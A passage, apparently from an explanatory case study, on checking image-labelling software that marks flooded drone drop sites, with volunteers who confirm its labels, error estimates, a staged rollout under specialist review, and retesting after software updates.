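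In the worst case these claims allow, the software makes 20 errors a night and the volunteers miss six of them. The volunteers also change about four correct labels to wrong ones, so ten labels end up wrong, half as many as with the software alone. The relief organisation has to decide whether ten is acceptable, and it should not treat all errors alike. Labelling a flooded site "dry" can lead to the loss of a package, while labelling a dry site "flooded" only removes one option.

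The case includes an exercise with real volunteers because the simulation's predictions for heavy loads need checking. The model-checking claim does not depend on an estimate of human behaviour, so it holds however tired the volunteers are, provided that the model matches the planner. But it guarantees only that somebody confirmed the label, and a tired volunteer may confirm a wrong label.

The organisation can gather some of the evidence by introducing the software in stages. At first, the software could label images while volunteers work on the same images without seeing its labels. This would measure the software's accuracy and the volunteers' unaided performance, but not how the volunteers respond to its advice. Next, volunteers could see the labels while a specialist checks every drop site before a drone leaves. The specialist's corrections would show how many errors the volunteers miss.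 After that, the specialist could check only a weekly sample.

Some changes don't require repeating all the tests. After a software update, the developers could first run the old and new versions on the stored images. If the new version makes new errors where volunteers normally accept its labels, the old catch rate no longer counts as evidence, and the developers need to run a new study with the volunteers. If it makes no new errors, a shorter study may be enough to check that the volunteers have not started to trust it too much. Until the results are available, the organisation can keep the old version or have the specialist check every drop site again.
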